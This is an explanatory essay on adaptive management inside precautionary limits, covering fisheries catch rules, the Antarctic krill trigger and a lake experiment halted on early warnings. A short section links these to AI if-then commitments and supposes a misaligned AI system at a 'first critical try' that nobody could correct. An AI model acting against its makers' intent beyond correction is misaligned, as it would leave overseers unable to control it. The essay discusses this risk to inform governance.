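# Adaptive management inside hard limits, and if-then commitments for AI

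## Limits, learning and the first critical try: the background

Adaptive management means managing an uncertain system by acting, monitoring the result and revising the action, with learning as one of the aims. Ecologists developed it in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and rivers, where nobody could reliably predict how nature would respond to a new policy. The precautionary approach, which governments endorsed at a United Nations conference in 1992, is the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. Some regulators combine the two by fixing a limit that an activity may not pass and leaving managers free to experiment below it. AI companies have made related promises to continue development until tests find a dangerous ability, then pause until safeguards are in place. People disagree about how far such arrangements can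 protect anyone, because some failures leave no chance to try again.

### Adaptive management

Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, trace the name "adaptive management" to a flight home from a workshop in Venezuela. The ecologist C. S. Holling had been reading about the Managua earthquake, whose survivors got more help from their extended families than from the city's formal services. The word "adaptive" seemed to him to fit ecosystems that recover in a similar way. He had published a theory of resilience in 1973, meaning a system's capacity to take a shock, reorganise and go on working much as before. That capacity has break points, and as people exploit a resource, a smaller shock becomes enough to ruin it, often with no visible sign that it has become more vulnerable.

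Holling's group set out the management side in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, Bazykin and colleagues, 1978). They criticized the standard environmental review, in which officials survey everything around a proposed project, predict its effects and then approve or reject a fixed plan. They thought the predictions would always miss a good deal, however much data officials collected, and that managers would do better to design policies they could correct. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who worked with Holling at the University of British Columbia, supplied much of the mathematics, especially in a 1986 book on methods.

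*Adaptive Management* (Williams and Brown, 2013) describes the procedure in two phases. In the planning phase, managers and the people affected agree on objectives, list the possible actions, write down rival models of what each action would do, and design the monitoring. In the second phase, managers choose an action, measure what happens, compare the result with each model's prediction, put more trust in the models that predicted well, and choose again. Every so often they pause to check whether the objectives and the list of actions still make sense. Managers have regulated American duck hunting in roughly this way since 1995. According to Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, they set the rules each year from competing population models and adjust their confidence in each model as new counts come in.

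Such cases are uncommon. Williams and Brown found relatively few success stories after 40 years, and Johnson and Pine describe many programmes as adaptive in name only. The people in these programmes typically haven't written down alternative hypotheses or decided what would change if the results were disappointing, so after some years they have plenty of data but have learned nothing from it.

Adaptive management can pursue learning passively or actively. In the passive form, managers build the single best model they can from past data, act as if it were true, and revise it as new data arrive. In the active form, they keep several models in play and choose actions partly to learn which is right. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, illustrate the weakness of the passive form with the Florida Everglades, where wading birds had declined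 drastically. In 1985 the authorities began releasing water in roughly its natural seasonal pattern, on the theory that the birds needed it. But some of the ibis may have moved to the Carolinas, and the birds may have depended on feeding grounds at the edge of the marsh, mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either explanation was correct, the birds would not come back, and managers would not be able to tell why from the monitoring.

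Walters and Holling also show how to decide whether an experiment is worth doing. Suppose the managers of a fishery believe that the fish stock is already at its most productive size, while some scientists think a larger stock would yield far more. The only way to find out is to cut catches and let the stock grow. In this example, present policy has a long-term value of 1.0 whichever side is right. The experiment has a value of 0.5 if the managers are right, because fishers lose catch for nothing, and 2.0 if the scientists are right. If each side is equally likely to be right, the experiment's average value is 1.25. It beats present policy as long as the probability that the managers are right is below two-thirds.

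They also found that with a single, unique system, the risks of experimenting often outweigh the value of what managers would learn. The balance changes drastically when there are many similar lakes or fish populations, because managers can try a new policy on a few and compare them with the rest. In the simple harvest problems that researchers had computed by then, the best choice in a given year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change, because small experiments involved some loss and taught little.

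### The precautionary approach

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the most widely cited statement of precaution. Under it, where an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protective measures. According to a study for the conservation body IUCN, this replaced the usual presumption in favour of development, under which a mine or a chemical with unknown effects went ahead until someone could prove harm. The proof often came too late to help.

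The Rio wording contains no number, no standard of evidence for a "threat" and no ban on anything. IUCN distinguishes weak versions of the principle, under which governments may act before they are certain, from strong ones, which can prohibit any activity that poses a threat unless its proponents show that it is safe. Rio is nearer the weak end because it refers to cost and to each state's capabilities. A hard limit is a value of some measured quantity that the activity may not pass, whatever the expected benefit. Setting one is one way to turn the general rule into something an inspector can check.

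Precaution and active learning conflict most where harm may be permanent, because an active experiment is a deliberate disturbance with an unknown result. Holling and colleagues recognized this early and listed the conditions under which trial and error works: the experiment should not destroy the experimenter, or at least must leave someone to learn from it; it should not change the environment irreversibly; and the experimenter must be able and willing to start again. They thought these conditions were becoming harder to meet. Engineers can test the parts of a nuclear plant until they break, but not the whole plant. Even a mistake that people could undo in principle may become permanent in practice because they have put so much money and prestige into the plan.

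The fishery example shows why comparing averages is not enough. Suppose the bad outcome is 0 instead of 0.5, because the stock collapses and never returns, and its probability is 40 per cent. The experiment then averages 1.2, which still beats present policy. A manager who follows the average will accept a 40 per cent chance of losing the fishery for good. Someone who thinks that risk is unacceptable needs a hard limit, a rule that holds however large the expected gain.

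Several writers on adaptive management accept that it is unsuitable for some decisions. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* rules it out where there is only one decision point, where the outcome is irreversible, or where nobody will be able to change the decision later. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, the legal scholar Holly Doremus says adaptive management requires a gap in knowledge that matters to the decision, a plausible way to fill that gap in time, and a plausible way to adjust the decision afterwards.

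Doremus has also argued that precaution and science do not always conflict. In a passage that Ruhl and Fischman (2010) quote, she writes that for repeated decisions with no "safe" choice, "precaution and science are not in tension", since both favour small steps and attention to the results. If a species is already dying out under present policy, keeping that policy is also risky. She gives the example of permits to fill wetlands. Nobody can reverse a permit once the wetland has gone, but officials make the same kind of decision repeatedly and can learn from the damage each one causes. Learning is therefore possible even when harm is irreversible, provided the loss is small enough and the remaining cases are similar enough for someone to use the lesson.

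### Learning inside a limit

Bounded adaptive management is a convenient label for adaptive management inside a limit fixed in advance on precautionary grounds. Much of its vocabulary comes from fisheries. *The Precautionary Approach to Fisheries and Its Implications for Fishery Research*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, distinguishes the target, the state managers aim for, from the limit, which they should run very little risk of crossing. Managers can also place a trigger between normal operation and the limit. The trigger is a measured value that sets off a response agreed beforehand, such as a cut, a halt or a new safeguard. The buffer is the distance between the limit or trigger and the level at which serious harm is thought to begin.

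FAO compares the fishery manager to a ship's captain who steers for a destination while watching the depth under the keel. In an invented example, a ferry that reaches 2 metres below the waterline crosses a badly charted bay every day. The target is a crossing of twenty minutes. Serious harm begins at a depth of 2 metres, where the ferry runs aground. The owner sets a limit of 3 metres, and the captain may not enter shallower water, however much time a short cut would save. The trigger is an alarm that sounds at 4 metres, when the captain must stop the engine and turn back. The limit leaves a buffer of 1 metre before grounding, and the trigger leaves 2 metres.

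The captain is free to learn in water deeper than 4 metres. A passive learner takes the best route on the old chart and corrects the chart as depth readings come in. An active learner sometimes takes a slower route because nobody has measured the depth there. Either way, after a few months the captain has a better chart and probably a quicker route.

The alarm comes before the limit because a ferry cannot stop at once. Suppose this one drifts 30 metres after the engine stops, over a seabed that rises 1 metre in every 50, so it loses 0.6 metres of depth. If the depth sounder can also read 0.3 metres too deep, the ferry at worst comes to rest in 3.1 metres of water, just inside the limit. If the seabed is twice as steep, it comes to rest in 2.5 metres, past the limit but without hitting the bottom. This is overshoot, meaning movement past a limit after the decision to stop, caused by delay,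 measurement error or momentum. Fishing fleets overshoot in a similar way, as FAO notes, because owners have money tied up in boats and slow-growing fish take years to recover.

If the seabed has a rock pinnacle, the captain may get no alarm before the collision. A buffer is only as reliable as the estimate of how suddenly conditions can change, and the owner has to choose the buffer before the crossings that would test that estimate. FAO adds that triggers may be unusable where managers most need them, because with scarce data or a highly variable stock nobody can tell whether the fishery is at its target or at its limit. Similarly, if the sounder can be wrong by 2 metres, the captain can't reliably distinguish an alarm level of 4 metres from a limit of 3.

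The limit also restricts what the captain can learn. The captain can't cross it to find out whether a 2.8-metre shoal is passable, and the finding about small experiments suggests that the safest trials may often be the least informative. Some learning will bear on the limit itself. With a more accurate sounder, for example, the owner might reasonably set the alarm at 3.7 metres. The owner should make that decision on land after reviewing the readings, rather than leave it to a captain who is running late. Taking more soundings won't help if storms move the sandbanks every week. The U.S. Department of the Interior similarly warns in its technical guide for resource managers that knowledge does not accumulate if the system changes faster than people learn about it.

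Adaptive management also carries a political risk. Doremus warns that agencies can use it as cover for postponing controversial limits on economic activity. The promise to adjust later then replaces the limit, leaving the arrangement without bounds.

### The AI versions, and six questions

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the company will delay or halt its work if they are not. The AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky has developed this design. The capability threshold is the level of the dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the promise applies. A company may go past the threshold once the safeguards are ready, so the threshold works more like the ferry's alarm than its 3-metre limit.

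The main objection to relying on such promises concerns the first critical try, the first time an AI system is in a position where its misalignment (goals or behaviour at odds with what its makers intended) would be catastrophic and nobody could correct it afterwards. Lessons from weaker systems might not apply then, and after a failure nobody would be able to use what they had learned. If the objection holds, people can't rely on trial and error when they most need it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has pressed this objection, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined it at length.

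How much a limit protects, on a ferry or in an AI laboratory, depends on the answers to six questions.

- What is measured? A sounder reads depth more or less directly, while fishery managers have to estimate a stock they cannot see.
- Where does the limit sit, and how much buffer is there between it and serious harm?
- What happens when data are missing? The captain of a ferry with a dead sounder can go back to charted water. For fish stocks without data, FAO suggests keeping deaths from fishing to a quarter of the natural death rate or less.
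- Who may move the limit, and on what evidence?
- Who stops the activity, and does that person lose money by stopping it?
- What happened when the activity reached the limit?

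## Catch ceilings in fisheries: stock rules and the Antarctic krill limit

Fisheries managers have used numerical limits for decades, and many now set catches with a harvest control rule, a formula agreed in advance that turns an estimate of the size of a fish stock into a permitted catch. Its purpose is partly political. *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management*, by Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues, compares managers who adopt such a rule to Odysseus tied to the mast. A larger catch will always be tempting, so they commit beforehand to refusing it when the stock is low.

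### From a stock estimate to a catch

Annex II of the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement made the idea an international obligation. The treaty covers fish that migrate over long distances or live on both sides of the boundary between national waters and the high seas. States choose a limit and a target, called reference points, for each stock. They must agree beforehand what they will do as a stock approaches its limit, and set provisional reference points where data are poor.

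The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks in the Northeast Atlantic, uses a four-step rule.

1. Scientists estimate the limit biomass, the weight of spawning fish below which the stock may produce too few young to replace itself.
2. They add a precautionary buffer for error in the stock estimate, commonly by multiplying the limit by about 1.4. If the estimate for a stock is at this higher level, the chance that the real stock is below the limit is about 5 per cent.
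3. They choose a trigger biomass, often at that same higher level. When the stock is at or above the trigger, ICES advises the full fishing rate, which it expects to give the largest catch the stock can sustain.
4. When the stock is below the trigger, ICES reduces the rate in proportion to the biomass. If the stock would stay below the limit even without fishing, it advises a catch of zero.

Suppose a stock has a limit of 100,000 tonnes, a trigger of 140,000 tonnes and a full fishing rate of 0.30. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the rate as the share of the stock that the fleet catches in a year. (ICES uses a slightly different measure, the instantaneous rate of death from fishing.) Below the trigger, the calculation is:

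rate = 0.30 × (biomass ÷ 140,000)

If the real biomass is 105,000 tonnes and the scientists estimate it correctly, the rate is 0.225 and the quota is about 23,600 tonnes. If they overestimate the stock by 30 per cent, at 136,500 tonnes, the rate is about 0.29, almost the full rate, although the stock is only 5 per cent above its limit.

The damage is worse than the two rates suggest, because managers convert the rate into tonnes by multiplying it by the same mistaken biomass. The quota comes to about 39,900 tonnes, which is 38 per cent of the real stock, more than the rule allows for a healthy stock. To bring the stock back to the limit, the remaining fish would have to increase by 23 per cent after the correct catch and by 54 per cent after the mistaken one.

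Managers also often weaken rules on purpose by limiting how much quotas can change each year, because fishing companies dislike large swings. All six cases that Kvamsdal and colleagues examined, from Northeast Arctic cod to Alaska groundfish, had some provision that loosened the link between the stock indicator and the catch. If last year's quota in the example was 42,000 tonnes and the rule forbids cuts of more than 15 per cent, this year's quota can't be lower than 35,700 tonnes, about a third of the real stock, even if the stock estimate is perfect. Kirkwood and Smith warn in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies* that managers who can make only small changes each year may be unable to react in time to a decline.

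### Testing a rule before using it

Kirkwood and Smith distinguish rules that are precautionary in principle from rules that are precautionary in practice. Fisheries scientists find out which kind a rule is through management strategy evaluation, which tests the whole procedure on a simulated fishery before anyone applies it to a real one.

The scientists build a computer model of the fish and the fleet, called the operating model, and treat it as the real world. Each simulated year, the model generates survey and catch data with realistic errors. The scientists run the assessment and the control rule on those data alone, then subtract the resulting catch from the simulated stock before starting the next year. They know the true size of the simulated stock, so they can count how often it falls below the limit while the rule still permits fishing. Under the guidelines in FAO's *Precautionary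 Approach to Fishery Management*, managers should not accept a plan until someone has shown that it can avoid the outcomes they fear.

The International Whaling Commission used the method early and unusually thoroughly. Its scientists had often failed to agree on the state of whale stocks, which was a major reason the commission declared a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Over the next decade, the scientists developed a new procedure with a catch limit algorithm at its centre. The commission's overriding objective was an acceptably low risk of a stock falling below 54 per cent of carrying capacity, the number of whales the environment can support. Below that level, the permitted catch was zero. A procedure could aim for high and steady catches only after meeting this objective.

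The scientists tested five candidate procedures. Each trial simulated 100 years of whaling, and they ran every scenario at least 100 times. In the mild trials, the whales followed conventional population models and the surveys were unbiased. In the robustness trials, the scientists broke those assumptions one after another, with surveys that were consistently too high or too low, false records of past catches, occasional epidemics, and a deteriorating environment. All five procedures performed satisfactorily, but they differed much more in the robustness trials than in the mild ones.

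The commission chose the procedure that the scientist Justin Cooke had developed. It automatically lowers the catch limit when the assessment is less precise, which gives whalers a reason to support better surveys. The scientists also found that using a more realistic population model in the procedure did not necessarily improve the results, so a simple rule may be enough for fisheries that have little data. But the evidence for the procedure comes almost entirely from simulations, because the commission kept its moratorium and has not used the procedure to set commercial quotas.

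Simulations have also shown that some cautious-looking rules do not work. Kirkwood and Smith describe a rule for new fisheries under which managers chose the largest catch calculated to have less than a 10 per cent chance of reducing the stock below 20 per cent of its unfished size. In tests, the simulated stock frequently fell below that level anyway, so the risk calculation was wrong.

A rule that passes the tests can still fail. Kirkwood and Smith point out that someone can almost always think of a hypothesis under which a given rule fails, so scientists have to judge which hypotheses are credible enough to include. They give the most weight to hypotheses supported by data from the stock itself, less to those supported by evidence from similar species or other regions, and the least to those based only on theory. Most simulations also leave out how fishers behave. A fleet with too many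 boats tends to press managers for higher limits, and few models include that pressure.

### The krill limit and the much lower trigger

Antarctic krill are shrimp-like crustaceans that live in enormous swarms, and most of the region's larger animals depend on them directly or indirectly. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 countries and the European Union, manages the fishery. Its founding convention requires members to prevent ecosystem changes that could not be reversed within two or three decades, or to minimize the risk of them.

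CCAMLR's scientists calculate a precautionary catch limit for krill with a computer model that projects the population 20 years ahead many times over, drawing the starting biomass and the supply of young krill at random from plausible ranges. They then look for two harvest rates, as CCAMLR (2026) explains:

- the rate at which the spawning stock has a 10 per cent chance of dropping below 20 per cent of its typical unfished size at some point in the 20 years;
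- the rate at which the stock, in the middle projection, ends the 20 years at 75 per cent of its unfished size.

They multiply the lower of the two by the estimated biomass to get the catch limit. The 20 per cent condition is meant to protect the krill, and the 75 per cent condition is meant to leave food for predators. In 2010 the biomass estimate for the fishing grounds in the southwest Atlantic was 60.3 million tonnes, and the rule gave a limit of 5.61 million tonnes a year, or about 9 per cent of that.

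Neither condition has a firm foundation. Simple fishery models suggest that a fleet gets the largest lasting catch by keeping a stock at about 50 per cent of its unfished size, while leaving all the krill to predators would mean keeping it at 100 per cent. CCAMLR chose the midpoint, 75 per cent. In the mid-1990s, Kirkwood and Smith called this figure largely arbitrary and expected scientists to refine it as they learned more about krill and its predators, but the rule still uses it. As for the 20 per cent condition, krill numbers vary so much naturally that, according to one of CCAMLR's working groups, the chance of falling below that level may exceed 10 per cent even without fishing.

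The 5.61-million-tonne limit has never restrained the fleet, because a much lower one applies first. In 1991, when the overall limit was 1.5 million tonnes, members worried that boats might take the whole amount from a small area. They agreed that if the catch passed 620,000 tonnes in a season, they would have to set limits for smaller areas. In 2007 they turned this figure into a "trigger level" that the fleet may not exceed until members have agreed how to divide the full limit among smaller areas. In this comparison the trigger counts as a hard limit, because the fishery closes for the rest of the season when the catch reaches it.

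CCAMLR set the trigger by adding together the largest catch that boats had ever taken in each subarea, whatever the year. The total is not based on krill biomass, and members left it unchanged when they raised the overall limit to 4 million tonnes in 2000, lowered it to 3.47 million in 2007 and raised it again in 2010. The trigger is now about 11 per cent of the full limit and 1 per cent of the estimated biomass. Though crude, it may still be safer than the full limit. CCAMLR cites modelling studies in which the risk of failing the convention's principles could increase substantially as catches rise from the trigger towards the full limit.

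CCAMLR goes further where nobody has yet assessed the stock. Under its rules for exploratory fisheries, a country must announce its plans in advance, and the scientists draw up a plan for the data its boats will collect. The commission then sets a catch limit not substantially above what the data plan requires. The fishery remains exploratory until the commission has enough information to estimate how much it could yield and how it might affect other species. For krill in areas without a limit of their own, the exploratory limit is 15,000 tonnes, according to Norway's Institute of Marine Research. This is a particularly clear case of bounded adaptive management, because the permitted catch depends on how much data is needed.

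FAO's guidelines similarly recommend that managers of any new fishery immediately cap both the catch and the size of the fleet, and keep the caps until an analysis of data justifies raising them. The aim is to stop the fleet from growing faster than managers can learn about its effects.

### What happened when the fleet reached the trigger

A single total does not stop boats from crowding into one place. Penguins and seals with young on land can't follow the krill far out to sea, so a catch that is a tiny share of the whole stock may still matter near a colony. In 2009, members therefore divided the trigger among four subareas. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07* (2021), a later version of that agreement, states that the purpose is to protect predators, particularly land-based ones. The shares added up to 130 per cent so that boats had some choice about where to fish within the overall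 total.

The cap for the Antarctic Peninsula was 155,000 tonnes, and the catch tables in CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) suggest that it worked. From 2013 to 2024, the total catch in the four subareas rose from about 216,000 to 498,000 tonnes. The peninsula catch stayed between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes and never exceeded the cap by more than about 6 per cent.

Unlike the trigger, the division had an expiry date. Members extended it by one year in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023. In 2024 they failed to agree on another extension, and the division lapsed at the end of that season. CCAMLR's reports record only a lack of consensus. In *The krill crisis*, the journalist Tiara Walters (2026) writes that China and Russia blocked the renewal.

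The next season's catch was the largest on record for the area, and the boats also fished in different places. The table gives the figures in tonnes, and its last column lists the caps that scientists discussed in 2025 to replace the old ones.

| Subarea | Cap until 2024 | Catch in 2024 | Catch in 2025 | Cap discussed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.1, Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 | 248,000 |
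| 48.2, South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 | 263,500 |
| 48.3, South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 | 201,500 |
| 48.4, South Sandwich Islands | 93,000 | 0 | 0 | 93,000 |
| All four together | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 | 620,000 |

CCAMLR closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, four months before the season was due to end, which it had never had to do before. The catch exceeded the 620,000-tonne trigger by just over 4,900 tonnes, or 0.8 per cent. The fleet had been catching about 3,300 tonnes a day in July, so the excess equalled about a day and a half of fishing. Boats report their catches in five-day blocks and have two more days to send each report. If officials had waited for reported catches to reach the trigger, they might have closed the fishery a week late, with the catch some 23,000 tonnes over.

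The limit held in the sense that fishing stopped at the trigger. But the Scientific Committee of CCAMLR concluded that the trigger on its own "is not precautionary", because the catch had become so concentrated. More than half of it came from the peninsula, where boats caught more than twice what the old cap allowed. The committee said this increase could not have happened if the division had remained in force. It also noted that sea ice and the patchiness of the krill may have affected where the boats went, so the lapse may not explain the whole shift. The catch figures are also an uncertain measure of how many krill died, since some escape through the nets and die afterwards.

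Members discussed several replacements at their October 2025 meeting. Norway proposed a separate limit of about 668,000 tonnes for the peninsula, spread over five smaller zones and two seasons, and about 501,000 tonnes for the other three subareas. As Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reports, this would have raised the total to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, but it failed. A proposal from the European Union and others to divide the existing total again also failed.

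In the 2026 season, the fleet reached the same single total of 620,000 tonnes on 12 August, and the fishery closed early for the second year running, Delfino (2026) reports in *Antártida*. Only about 11 krill vessels were operating, according to The Fish Site. Catch limits do not restrict the number or power of boats, and Kirkwood and Smith say that in most cases a strategy with no control over fishing capacity is not precautionary.

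The October 2026 meeting did not produce a new division either. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that two weeks of talks ended without new krill measures. Members agreed to hold an extra meeting on krill management and a protected area around the peninsula before their 2027 session, according to *The Tide Is Turning* (Eco News, 2026). For the season that opened on 1 December 2026, the fleet again has one overall catch limit and no subarea caps.

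Much of this follows from CCAMLR's consensus rule, which lets a single member block any new measure. Norway and China together took 89 per cent of the 2025 catch, and *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that both want larger harvests and have been adding vessels. Either could veto a tighter limit, and members who want more protection could veto a looser one. The failure of Norway's proposal shows how hard it is to raise the total. Without agreement, the trigger stayed in force because it lasts until members agree to change it, but the subarea caps lapsed because members had to agree to keep them.

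In the 2025 CCAMLR debate, most delegations accepted that the present arrangement needs replacing, but they disagreed about whether the replacement should allow larger catches and whether it should wait for the protected area. China pointed out that the trigger dates from the 1990s and called for changes based on the best available science. Australia wanted the old division of the catch restored immediately and said that the fishery should not develop faster than members can monitor it. In WeAreAquaculture's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year*, one company argues that the management system should spread the catch instead of relying on where krill and boats happen to be each year.

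### Whether stocks under such rules do better

The broadest comparison supports strict management but does not isolate the effect of control rules. In 2020, the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn and colleagues compiled trends for formally assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were increasing and near the usual target levels. In regions with less developed management, fishing rates were about three times as high and fish were about half as abundant.

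The difference is large, but the well-managed regions are mostly rich. They have regular surveys, enforcement at sea and governments that can afford to compensate fishers, and any of these could explain part of the gap. Governments also tend to assess their most valuable stocks. A better test would compare similar stocks with and without a control rule under the same government, or follow the same stocks before and after a government adopted one.

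The krill fishery provides a small version of the before-and-after test, at least for the fleet's behaviour. The peninsula catch stayed near its cap for twelve seasons, then more than doubled in the first season without it. This is good evidence that a hard limit can restrain a growing industry, but much weaker evidence about the effect on penguins or krill. The Scientific Committee warned that its measures of how concentrated the catch had become do not directly measure the effect on the ecosystem.

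### What cautious catches can teach

The main scientific objection to low catch limits is that they produce little information about the effects of higher catches. If a fleet takes 1 per cent of the krill each year, natural variation will hide any effect on the stock as a whole. After thirty years of such catches, managers may know no more about what would happen at 5 per cent than they did at the start. If they chose the limit because they lacked data, it could then stay in place for the same reason. Walters and Holling similarly found that small experiments yield little information.

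Kirkwood and Smith accept part of this. They think deliberate changes in catches may reduce overfishing in the long run, but that experiments which increase fishing in the short term are less precautionary. Cutting catches to see whether the stock grows, as in Walters and Holling's example, would not show how a lightly fished stock responds to heavier fishing.

One reply is to run the experiment on a small part of the resource. FAO's guidelines suggest trying different harvest levels on separate subpopulations and using areas closed to fishing for comparison. The total catch can then stay under its limit while local catches vary considerably. This works best if the subpopulations are separate. In the krill fishery, some members object to managing the peninsula on its own because currents connect it to the other subareas. A local experiment can also harm a local penguin colony even if the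 total catch stays under its limit.

Another reply is that people can learn a lot without catching more. Acoustic surveys measure krill biomass directly, and scientists have monitored penguins, flying birds and seals at sites around the Antarctic for decades. Better surveys cannot show how the ecosystem would respond to a catch nobody has taken, but they can remove other reasons for caution. Under a rule like the whaling commission's, a more precise estimate raises the permitted catch without changing the standard of safety.

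Managers can also test the limit itself. Irwin and Conroy (2013), in *Consideration of reference points for the management of renewable resources*, recommend viewing reference points as hypotheses within adaptive management. The 75 per cent in the krill rule is in effect a guess about how much krill the predators need. A programme to test it would state beforehand what penguin numbers or breeding success to expect if the guess is right, and what managers will change if the results differ.

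In the 2025 season, the peninsula catch rose by 118 per cent from the year before. A change that large can be informative, but nobody had planned it, written down predictions or set aside a similar area for comparison. The Scientific Committee's list of unfinished work for the new management system included a monitoring programme, a way to pay for it and a method for judging whether any new measure was working. The fleet took the risk of a large experiment, but scientists are likely to learn much less from it than they could have.

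One of the options the United Kingdom proposed in 2025 would have joined the two more carefully. It began with the divided caps in the table and allowed the peninsula's share to rise to 395,000 tonnes over three years. Alongside the increase, members could have spread the catch over smaller zones, closed some areas and expanded monitoring of krill and their predators. The Scientific Committee discussed it with the other proposals and did not reach consensus.

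## A lake experiment stopped on early warnings, and safe operating spaces

The krill trigger is a fixed tonnage that CCAMLR's members set using old catch records. Lake managers often have no comparable figure, because the amount of pollution that sets off an algal bloom differs between lakes and between years. Some ecologists have therefore looked for warnings in how an ecosystem fluctuates, which might show that it is losing resilience even if nobody knows its threshold. In 2015 a team led by Michael Pace of the University of Virginia used such a warning to stop a whole-lake experiment.

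### Peter Lake in the summer of 2015

In *Reversal of a Cyanobacterial Bloom in Response to Early Warnings* (2017), Pace, Carpenter and colleagues compared three lakes. They added nutrients to Peter Lake, a small, deep lake in northern Michigan, until a warning appeared. They added nutrients to a second lake without stopping and left a third, Paul Lake, alone.

Researchers began fertilising Peter Lake on 1 June (Batt, Eason and Garmestani 2019, *Time scale of resilience loss*). Each day they added nitrogen and 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre of lake surface. Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson (2019) estimate in *Long-term studies and reproducibility* that this phosphorus dose was about ten times the natural supply. Sensors in Peter and Paul Lakes measured algal pigment every five minutes.

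The team watched variance, which measures how widely the readings swing around their average, and autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) describes the alarm rule from the previous summer's experiment. The researchers calculated both statistics over a moving 28-day window and counted an alarm when the fertilised lake's values rose more than two standard deviations above Paul Lake's. Heat waves and storms affect both lakes, so the comparison removes some changes unrelated to nutrients. For 2015 the researchers again set the boundaries in advance, and they had already committed to a halt in their grant proposal.

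The statistics passed the boundaries, and the team stopped fertilising Peter Lake after 28 days. By then it had added 87 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre, about a third of the previous summer's total. Algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH fell rapidly to levels similar to those in Paul Lake. The lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. Pace told Samarrai (2017), in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

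Halting the daily supply of nutrients to Peter Lake reversed a bloom that had already begun. Reversing it was enough because the algae declined once the supply ended, and because the people reading the sensors also controlled the supply. But phosphorus from farmland can keep washing out of the soil for years after farmers use less fertiliser. Pace said the method could work if managers can cut nutrients quickly or treat the algae, but that reducing nutrients from the start would be better.

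The experiment also had only one lake in each condition, and Peter Lake does not always respond to nutrients in the same way. Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson looked back at nine summers in which researchers had fertilised it. In seven, the amount of algae was roughly what they would expect from the dose. In 2013 and 2014 it was far lower, apparently because the water was unusually dark. So nobody can be sure that Peter Lake would have had a lasting bloom in 2015 without the halt. The best evidence that the halt prevented one is that the algae declined rapidly after the nutrients stopped.

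### Why the statistics can rise before a shift

Near some kinds of threshold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, because the processes that pull it back to normal have weakened. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. A simple model shows how it affects both statistics. Suppose that a share *a* of today's departure from normal remains tomorrow, when a new random disturbance is added to it:

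tomorrow's departure = *a* × today's departure + new disturbance

The autocorrelation from one day to the next is then equal to *a*, and the variance of the readings is:

variance = variance of the disturbances ÷ (1 − *a*²)

The variance of the readings is 1.33 times that of the disturbances if half of each departure remains after a day, 5.3 times if 90 per cent remains, and about 50 times if 99 per cent remains. The same weather therefore produces wider and longer swings as the lake loses its ability to recover.

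Batt and colleagues show why an early warning would be valuable. In their model lake, phosphorus passes between the water and the sediment. The lake stays clear until the yearly phosphorus supply reaches about 1.00 gram per square metre, then becomes murky. Both states are stable between about 0.52 and 1.00, so a manager who overshoots the threshold by 1 per cent has to cut the supply by nearly half to make the lake clear again. In the simulations, autocorrelation rose steeply as the lake approached the threshold.

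The formula also shows how the alarm can mislead. If storms become more violent, the variance rises even though the lake recovers as fast as before, so the team needed Paul Lake for comparison. A single large shock can push a lake over its threshold before slowing shows in the data. The shift itself also raises both statistics. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulation and notes that some studies had not made sure to calculate their signals from data before the shift. If the data include the shift, the rise it causes can be mistaken for an early warning. The Peter Lake team mostly avoided this problem by acting on the alarm as the data came in.

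### Missed and false alarms

The most favourable evidence comes from small experimental lakes. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to Peter Lake over three years and found warning signals more than a year before the food web shifted. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) examined six whole-lake nutrient additions. Algae bloomed in five of them, and at least one indicator gave advance warning in all but one case.

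"At least one" is a lenient standard, however. If a team watches eight independent statistics and each has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 57 per cent. In the 2014 experiment, Peter Lake bloomed after 70 days, and both variance and autocorrelation had risen more than 55 days earlier. Tuesday Lake received the same dose and did not bloom, but its autocorrelation rose after about two weeks. Carpenter, Batt and colleagues counted this as a correct forecast of no bloom because the variance had not risen as well. A manager who relied on autocorrelation alone would have stopped unnecessarily.

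Buelo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, combined several of these experiments to compare true and false alarms. The alarm rate for the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 2.5 to 8.3 times higher when a lake was heading for a bloom than when it was not, depending on what the sensors measured. For autocorrelation, true alarms were no more frequent than false ones on any measure. Yet Batt and colleagues report that the 2015 team identified its warning from increased autocorrelation, so the halt at Peter Lake rested at least partly on a statistic that later performed badly.

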